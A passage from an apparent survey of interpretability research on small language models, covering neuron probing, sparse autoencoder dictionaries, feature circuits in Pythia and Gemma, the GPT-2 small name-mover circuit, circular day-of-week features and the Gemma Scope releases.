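In seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found that properties of a whole passage often had their own neuron, usually in the middle layers. Examples include neurons for French, US patent documents and the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Ablating such a neuron made the model's predictions worse on the matching kind of text and left them almost unchanged elsewhere. In Pythia-70M, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by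 an average of 8%. In Pythia-6.9B the rise was only 0.2%, so a neuron in a large model can detect French very well without having much influence on how the model writes it.

Compound words gave the opposite result. The researchers probed for 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons seemed to detect a pair almost perfectly in the probing data, but fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. One neuron in Pythia-70M responds to "prime factors", but in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

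A combination of neurons can still identify the phrase. For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in one layer that all fire on it but otherwise respond to different things. The sum of their activations is almost always higher for "social security" than for any other phrase. This is the kind of superposition that toy models had predicted, and Gurnee and colleagues believed theirs was the first example in the neurons of a real language model. Phrases suit superposition because a token can complete only one phrase of a given length, so the features for two such phrases never need to be active together. Indirect evidence from the weights suggests that the first quarter of the MLP layers relies on superposition much more than the rest.

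Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the effect of size varied by property. Some properties, including facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words took about as many neurons at every size. For some very simple properties, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, much as a larger dictionary splits one feature into several.

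A good score doesn't guarantee that a neuron's label is right. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the probing data to lower the score. Neurons that seemed to identify athletes in a particular sport fired on anything related to that sport, except for the hockey neuron, which looked more like a neuron for Canada. Probing also provides little evidence about causes unless researchers add an ablation, and it can find only properties they have listed in advance.

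### Labelling features automatically

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues did not need such a list in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They trained sparse autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using between 5 and 50 million activations. A run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Unlike Bricken and colleagues, they used the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation, which halves the memory the autoencoder needs.

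To label thousands of features, they adapted a procedure that OpenAI had developed for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It works much like Anthropic's test with Claude, but uses two models. GPT-4 described each feature from five text fragments with high activations, and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations on ten others, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

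GPT-4 described the first five features in one dictionary as responding to parts of names (score 0.33), actions (−0.11), the letter W (0.55), the number 5 (0.57) and legal terms (0.19). The negative score means that the description was worse than no description for predicting when that feature fires.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with four other sets of directions: random ones, the individual entries of the residual stream, and those found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for the directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. The comparison used 150 directions of each type per layer. The sparse features scored far higher than the others in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but their lead shrank in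 later layers. They did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer.

The decline may partly reflect the scoring method, because GPT-4 received only the text that activates a feature. Features near the output are often easiest to describe by what they make the model write next. Scores also fell considerably when the researchers tested descriptions on random fragments alone, although the sparse features stayed ahead.

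The comparison with neurons is less clear. The entries of the residual stream are not neurons, and there is little reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. In this study they were no easier to interpret than random directions. When the researchers applied their method to MLP layers, they found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, but outside the early layers, large parts of the dictionary never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score.

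### Swapping features between two sentences

Cunningham and colleagues next tested whether their features affect the answer in the Mary-and-John task. They ran Pythia-410M on a base sentence, such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and on a target sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then used activation patching on a chosen set F of features in one layer, copying their values from the target run into the base run:

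x′ = x + Σ (tⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ, summed over the features j in F

Here fⱼ is a feature's activation in the base sentence, tⱼ is its activation in the target sentence, and dⱼ is its direction. The researchers made the change at every token position and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions still were from those for the target sentence. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They searched over 50 examples to determine the order in which to add features to the set.

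Swapping features from the dictionary brought the predictions close to the target with fewer and smaller changes than swapping PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The researchers call the number of features relatively small, but they report it as a curve and don't say how many it takes to change the answer from "Bob" to "Vanessa".

The swap could not reproduce the target predictions exactly. Even if F contains every feature, the edited activation is the target's reconstruction plus the base sentence's reconstruction error, so it keeps whatever the dictionary failed to capture about "Bob." Sparser dictionaries had larger errors, and swaps that used them left the predictions further from the target. The errors also hurt general performance. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity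 from 25 to 40, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

Later work on the same task was more encouraging about control. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed comparing dictionaries with supervised features, which researchers compute directly from labelled examples of the relevant concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) searched more widely for good autoencoders and found that the best newer designs could change the model's answer almost as well as supervised features could. However, according to the post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, these autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task itself. Dictionaries trained on general text, like the ones for Pythia,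 lack that advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also began to trace how features connect into circuits. One feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M is active inside brackets and makes the model more likely to predict a closing bracket. To find what activates it, they took 20 passages in which it was strongly active, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn and ranked those features by how much the bracket feature weakened. Repeating this for earlier layers gave a tree of features for things that often come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. Testing each feature requires new runs of the model, so the method is slow for large dictionaries.

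### Estimating thousands of effects at once

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a much faster way to do this. They trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, plus one for the embeddings. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so there are more than 600,000 features at every token position.

They worked with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The first is the clean prompt and the second the patch prompt. A metric m summarises the output:

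m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a feature with activation a is the change in m when the researchers patch that feature alone:

IE = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

To avoid a separate run for each feature, the researchers used the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as each activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all activations at once. The estimate is then

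IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and that m falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of changing the activation from 4 to 0 is −0.3 × (0 − 4) = 1.2. An increase of 1.2 in m would multiply the odds of "are" against "is" by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from 4 to 0. Marks and colleagues found this accurate enough in most of the network, but it underestimated the effects in the earliest layers. They therefore calculated the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the two values and used the average. If the average in the example were −0.6 rather than −0.3, the estimated effect would be 2.4.

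The complete method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and split every activation into its features and its reconstruction error.
2. Calculate the gradient of m for every feature and every error.
3. Estimate each one's indirect effect, average it over many pairs of prompts and keep those whose effect, positive or negative, is larger than a chosen threshold. These are the nodes of the circuit.
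4. Estimate in a similar way how much of the effect passes from one node to another, and keep the strongest connections.

The reconstruction errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues treat each error as a separate node in the circuit, because leaving the errors out would have meant studying a damaged model. This way, the circuit at least shows where the output depends on something nobody has interpreted.

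### Agreement across a relative clause

The main example is a sentence that begins "The girls that the teacher sees". The next verb should be "have", because its subject is "girls". But the nearest noun is the singular "teacher", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "has". The clean and patch prompts differ only in whether the subject is "girl" or "girls".

In the circuit for Pythia-70M, some features at the subject detect whether the noun is singular or plural. This information takes two routes. On the first, it activates features that promote plural verbs in general, regardless of sentence structure. The second depends on features that recognise where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends. These features help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose a verb. Features in the later layers then raise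 the score of "have" or "has".

The same circuit accounts for much of the model's performance when a prepositional phrase comes between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". It has less in common with the circuits for simple sentences ("The parents are") and for verbs inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). Pythia-70M therefore seems to have a shared mechanism for skipping over intervening phrases, rather than a separate one for each construction.

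In the published version of the paper, Marks and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and found the same two routes. Gemma also has features that activate at a noun and stay active until its noun phrase ends, which give it another way to track whether the noun is singular or plural.

The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit has 223. Marks and colleagues set the threshold high so that they could label every node by hand, but the circuits explain less of the behaviour as a result.

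### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

To measure this, the researchers keep the nodes of circuit C as they are and replace everything else with its average value over the dataset. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the intact model and m(∅) is the value with every node replaced. If the intact model scored 4, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 1.63, the faithfulness would be (1.63 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.21. Both relative-clause circuits actually have a faithfulness of 0.21, so the account of how the two models choose the verb is based on nodes that reproduce about a fifth of the effect.

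Larger circuits reproduce more of a model's performance. Averaged over the four types of sentence, about 100 nodes reproduced more than half of Pythia's performance, and about 500 did the same for Gemma. The relative-clause circuit, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, appears to be one of the harder cases. All these figures leave out the first third of each network, because the early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuits.

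The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. This is good evidence that the model depends on those features.

Showing that the features are sufficient is harder. When the researchers removed the residual-stream error nodes from the circuits, performance dropped sharply, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. The relative-clause circuit also contains error nodes, which nobody can interpret directly, so the researchers assigned them a role based on their position and the nodes around them. Circuits built from better dictionaries seemed to depend less on error nodes, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this dependence could serve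 as a measure of a dictionary's quality.

The error nodes also complicate the comparison with neurons. Reproducing half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma, far more than the number of feature nodes. But Marks and colleagues point out that the counts aren't comparable, because one error node in Pythia is a list of 512 numbers, while a neuron is a single number. They also use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including those in the residual stream, which Cunningham and colleagues had found no more readable than random directions. A fairer comparison would use the hidden units of the MLP layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found their detectors for French and Go. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since reopened the question of whether circuits need many more neurons than features.

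Marks and colleagues also built circuits without choosing a task first. They grouped passages from the Pile by what happened inside Pythia-70M as it predicted the next token, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group consists of sequences that count upwards. Its circuit combines general features for succession with features for narrower patterns, such as an "A" that follows an earlier "A3". The narrow features carry forward the 3, and the general ones turn it into a 4. In another group the next word is "to", and the circuit has two separate mechanisms. One feature promotes "to" after words that it commonly follows, and another promotes it after an object, as in "direct the user to". The researchers had no systematic way to check these circuits and call evaluating them an open problem.

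### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

The last experiment tested whether a circuit is useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues turned Pythia-70M into a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the correct label as well as profession did. They then tested it on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

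Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), first computes the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then reads the features in it and ablates those that shouldn't affect the task. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the same biased examples with those features still switched off. The circuit for Pythia had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women.

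The results below are percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method (Pythia-70M) | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Ablating random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
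| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Before the change, the classifier was mostly sorting people by gender. After SHIFT with retraining, it was as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method that bases the decision on how closely a text matches a list of named concepts, helped less. The researchers had also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Using the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove didn't work well either, since the neurons that encoded gender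 also encoded profession.

On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to 76.0%, less than the 90.2% that concept bottleneck probing achieved, and lowered accuracy on gender from 81.9% to 51.5%. Most of the gain on profession came with retraining, which raised accuracy to 95.0%, with 92.9% for the worst group.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove an unwanted signal without knowing in advance what it is. The experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because they designed it around gender and were also the ones who judged the features. They acknowledge that labels can vary between annotators.

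A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this dataset of biographies is too easy a test. A dictionary whose features only recognised particular tokens, presumably words such as "she" and "his", would have been enough to remove the bias. In the post's experiments on Pythia-70M, the bias could be removed from the classifier without a sparse autoencoder. The same should hold for Gemma, according to the post, because the problem lies in the data. A harder test would involve concepts that no single word reveals. The post's example is separating a preference for correct answers from a preference for flattering ones in a model that scores chatbot answers.

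## GPT-2 small: one model mapped by many groups

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. It can't follow instructions, and few people would choose it for practical work today. Researchers still study it because its weights are public and it runs on a laptop. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* ran 300 prompts and recorded the activations in about ten minutes on a MacBook.

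Researchers now also use GPT-2 small because others have already studied it. Wang and colleagues published a detailed account of how it handles the Mary-and-John task in 2022, so anyone with a new method can check whether the method finds the same parts of the network. Several groups have since published dictionaries for the model, and other groups have tested those dictionaries in ways the original developers didn't.

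### Public dictionaries and a site for browsing them

The researcher Joseph Bloom released the most widely used dictionaries in 2024. According to their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, there are 12, each for a different point in the residual stream. Each has 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension of the stream, for a total of about 295,000. Bloom used the standard design with a sparsity penalty and trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens of web text.

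Anyone can look through these features on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Each feature has a page with an automatic label, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and how often it fires. Visitors can also enter text to see which features respond, and they can steer some of the models. By 2026 they could search more than 50 million features and other directions from dozens of models.

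Feature 9006 at the input to layer 2 is a typical example (layers are numbered from zero). On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini's label for it is "phrases related to cleanliness and orderliness". The tokens it promotes most include "neat", "tidy" and the word endings "ness" and "liness", which fit the label. The tokens it suppresses most, such as "CVE" and "ioxide", have no obvious theme. The feature fires on 0.008% of tokens, or about one in 12,500. Ten of the model's 12 layers run after this point, so the feature could have large effects that its list of promoted tokens doesn't show.

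Other groups have mapped other parts of the model. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes dictionaries for the attention layer outputs, with interpretable features in every layer. OpenAI and Apollo Research released dictionaries for the residual stream. There is also a cross-layer transcoder, which links features in different layers.

### The attention heads behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues mapped attention heads rather than features. They found that 26 of the model's 144 heads account for most of its performance on the Mary-and-John task. Each head matters only at certain positions, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Some heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then steer attention away from "John", and three name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

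The model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". They can find "went" because an earlier head has recorded there that the preceding word was "John". Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" again. In this circuit, their output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John".

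To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the earlier heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Changing the position information lowered the logit difference almost as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

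When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference was still 87% of its normal value. When they removed all three name movers, it fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. The model might have other backups like these, so the 87% result doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the results still matched. The results matched for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups, such as all the name movers. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the two of 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing some of what the model does on this task. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's score, matched the intact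 model even better than the full circuit did, but it did worse when heads were removed. A close match to a model's normal output is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

If the circuit works by picking the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

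The circuit is still a reference case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's explanation of it. GPT-5 names the main groups of heads correctly but credits the work to Anthropic, although most of Wang's team worked at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the logit of the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention.

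### Can features reveal when the model will fail?

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a preprint from May 2026, used Bloom's dictionary to study the model's mistakes on the same task. The researchers generated 300 prompts from 29 first names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. A prompt counted as a success only if the model's first word was the correct name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61.

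For each prompt, the researchers recorded all 24,576 features at the input to layer 8, before any of the name movers run. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens and compared its average on failed and successful prompts. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. After a strict correction for testing so many features, 146 differed significantly between the two groups, and 105 had a d above 0.8 in absolute value.

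Feature 17,491 had the largest difference (d = 2.93), with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It barely activated unless the prompt's object was "the keys", one of the eight objects used. Neuronpedia's label for it concerns cryptographic keys, which at first suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys and losing track of the names. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys (93%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7%).

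To check whether the feature caused the failures, the researchers then ablated it at every token of the 45 prompts about keys. If it had been interfering with the task, accuracy should have risen, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. This rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is responsible. Several features might share the effect, since the next nine on the list each had a d of at least 2.66, or the damage might occur in an earlier layer.

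Next, they tested how well the features predict failure. The measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

| What the predictor could use | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 features with the largest differences | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
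| The 768 numbers of the residual stream, without a dictionary | 0.929 |

The dictionary therefore made the signal easier to name but added almost nothing to the prediction. A search for the word "keys" would score about as well as feature 17,491. It would catch 42 of the 61 failures and correctly pass 236 of the 239 successes, for an AUC of (42/61 + 236/239) / 2 = 0.838.

The last check repeated the study with prompts generated from five random seeds. The failure rate on prompts about keys was always between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. Without the prompts about keys, just five features differed significantly between failures and successes.

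The effect of the word "keys" is therefore real, but the features don't explain it. The scoring rule may, because "the keys to" is naturally followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car". A model that wrote "the" would have failed even if it ranked "Mary" far above "John".

### Days of the week on a circle

The results so far treat each feature as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some concepts need at least two. They represent the days of the week as points on a circle:

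position of day a = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

If Monday is day 0, it lies at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate can't distinguish them. A different direction could, but no single line can put every day next to both of its neighbours, because Sunday must also be next to Monday.

Any two features can be plotted in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a pair counts as a single two-dimensional feature. They exclude pairs that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, and pairs that are never active together, such as separate features for two dog breeds. A circular feature passes both tests because each coordinate constrains the other and both are usually active.

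A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many features that point in similar directions within the same plane. Two features would be enough to rebuild any point on the circle, but both would often have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers used this tendency to search Bloom's dictionaries of features for GPT-2 small. They grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In layer 7, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the researchers' measure of how two-dimensional a group is.

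Testing whether a model uses its circles requires a task that involves counting around them, such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 small got 8 of 49 questions about days right and 10 of 144 about months, while random guessing would get about 7 and 12. The causal tests therefore used two larger models instead, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered about 60% of the questions about days and at least 87% of those about months correctly.

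In these models, the researchers moved one day's position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries the information about which day the question mentions.

A model can represent the months as a circle without finding the answer by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8, as it does in ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model usually gave the sum, sometimes with an extra 100, and never became more likely to name a month. The circle for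 the answer appears only in later layers, after the addition.

Researchers also dispute whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the model halfway towards the next day changed its prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

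Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven separate features might describe them fairly well, but a list of features would leave out their order. They also tested Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, so none of these studies shows what the circles in GPT-2 small do.

### Keeping only the k strongest features

Bloom's dictionaries use the standard sparsity penalty λ, which makes feature activations too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the penalty and instead limited how many features can be active at once:

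f = TopK(E(x − b))

L = average over all x of ‖x − x̂‖²

For each token, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active features directly instead of trying different values of λ, and nothing in the loss pushes the kept values towards zero. TopK doesn't remove interference between features. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, two features that each had strength 2 both came out at 1, and an encoder using the same directions with k = 2 gives the same result. A fixed k also allows as many features for a full stop as for a word rich in meaning.

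The OpenAI team tested the method on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the residual stream with reconstructions from dictionaries of 131,072 features. For the same number of active features, TopK dictionaries harmed the model's predictions less than the other types did.

They also put together 61 tests for properties they expected a good dictionary to contain, and looked for the single feature that best detected each one. In GPT-2 small, TopK features generally did better than standard ones, and both did much better than single entries of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally helped, but with 512 features active at once in a stream of only 768 dimensions, detection got worse and the effects of ablating a feature spread across more output tokens.

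The largest dictionary, with 16 million features, was for GPT-4. The published formulas for how reconstruction error falls with dictionary size and computing power were also for GPT-4. The largest dictionary scored 98.2% on the share of loss recovered, a common measure of quality that gave 79% for Anthropic's one-layer model. Yet the same dictionary reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which supports Bricken and colleagues' suspicion that the measure overstates quality.

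### Separating a city's country from its continent

A feature that detects a property well may still be a poor tool for changing it. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether researchers could use the public dictionaries to change one fact about a city without changing another. If the dictionaries separate the two facts, copying Tokyo's "country" features into a prompt about Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

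The researchers used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small can name, with five worked examples in each prompt to help it answer. For each dictionary, a training procedure chose which features to swap at the city's name, and they tested the choice on pairs of cities not used in training. The score is the average of two percentages: how often the country changed as intended and how often the continent stayed the same.

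They compared the dictionaries with two alternatives. One is to swap individual entries of the residual stream, which Chaudhary and Geiger, like Marks and colleagues, call neurons. The other is distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples of the task to learn the directions to swap. The results below are for changing the country:

| What the researchers swapped | Country changed, layer 1 (%) | Continent kept, layer 1 (%) | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
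| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions learned from labelled examples | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Entries of the residual stream | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK features | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's features | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo's features, trained to preserve the output | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo's features, trained to preserve the output and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

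OpenAI's dictionary did about as well as the plain entries of the residual stream, and the other three did worse. Changing the continent while keeping the country gave similar scores. The supervised method found directions that separate the two facts, but none of the dictionaries had a set of features that separated them nearly as well.

The plain entries were a weak baseline. At layer 1, the procedure swapped 89% of them to change the country, so it replaced almost the whole activation and often changed the continent too. OpenAI's features weren't much more selective. Only about 2% of them were active for a given city, but the procedure swapped roughly 70% of the active ones.

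Reconstruction error probably explains part of Bloom's low score. When Chaudhary and Geiger passed the layer 1 activations through his dictionary without swapping anything, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's dictionary also failed to separate the facts, so reconstruction error can't be the whole explanation. Country and continent may also be especially hard to separate, because a city's country nearly always determines its continent and representing them separately does little to improve a dictionary's reconstruction of ordinary text.

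The result is compatible with the 61 detection tests by Gao and colleagues. A feature can indicate that a property is present even if the model also stores that property in many other features. But changing one fact alone requires finding all the features that store it, without changing those that store the other fact. This test also covered only 40 cities and two closely related facts, so it can't show how well the dictionaries would work for knowledge in general.

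## Gemma 2 and Gemma 3: public maps of every layer, and what they reveal about knowledge and language

Google DeepMind has trained and published dictionaries for every layer of models in two generations of Gemma, its family of open models. Most research groups can't afford to do this for a model more capable than GPT-2 small. Researchers need dictionaries of a more capable model because GPT-2 small is too weak for many questions about chatbots, such as why a model sometimes invents a fact instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

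### What the dictionaries cover

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the first release, which contains more than 400 dictionaries for Gemma 2. Together they have over 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. In the two smaller models, each layer has one dictionary for the output of the attention heads, one for the output of the MLP layer and one for the residual stream. Every dictionary comes in several versions that differ in sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 million gigabytes.

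| Model | Layers | Features per dictionary, every layer | Features per dictionary, selected layers (residual stream only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 | up to about 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 | up to about 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | none | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 42 | none | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The release also includes transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers have since used transcoders to trace how this model produces individual answers. They also commonly use Gemma 2 to compare steering methods.

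*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Gemma 3, which has models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Only the first three are below the ten-billion limit for a small model. All five have autoencoders and transcoders at every layer, and some of the new dictionaries span several layers, so researchers can follow a circuit from one layer to the next. Google DeepMind said the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, as quoted in *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* in the trade magazine Open Source For You. The company hopes researchers will use the suite to develop defences against problems such as hallucinations, or invented facts (Google DeepMind, 2025).

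### When a feature counts as active

Both releases use a design called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. The encoder first computes a value zᵢ for feature i, as in the standard autoencoder, and then applies the threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is greater than θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

L = average over all x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features )

If three features have a threshold of 1 and the encoder gives them the values 3, 0.6 and −0.2, JumpReLU returns 3, 0 and 0. A plain ReLU would keep the 0.6, which may only be interference from the first feature. An offset of −1 would remove it but would also reduce the 3 to 2. The penalty also avoids shrinking activations, because an active feature adds λ to the loss whether its strength is 3 or 30. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

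The thresholds are hard to train because a slight change in one usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to adjust the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues used an approximate gradient instead. JumpReLU rebuilt activations slightly better than other designs at the same sparsity, but people who rated features from Gemma 2 9B found JumpReLU features about as readable as TopK features.

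Of the text collections tested, the dictionaries did the least damage to the model's predictions on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this difference arises because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

### Features for known and unknown names

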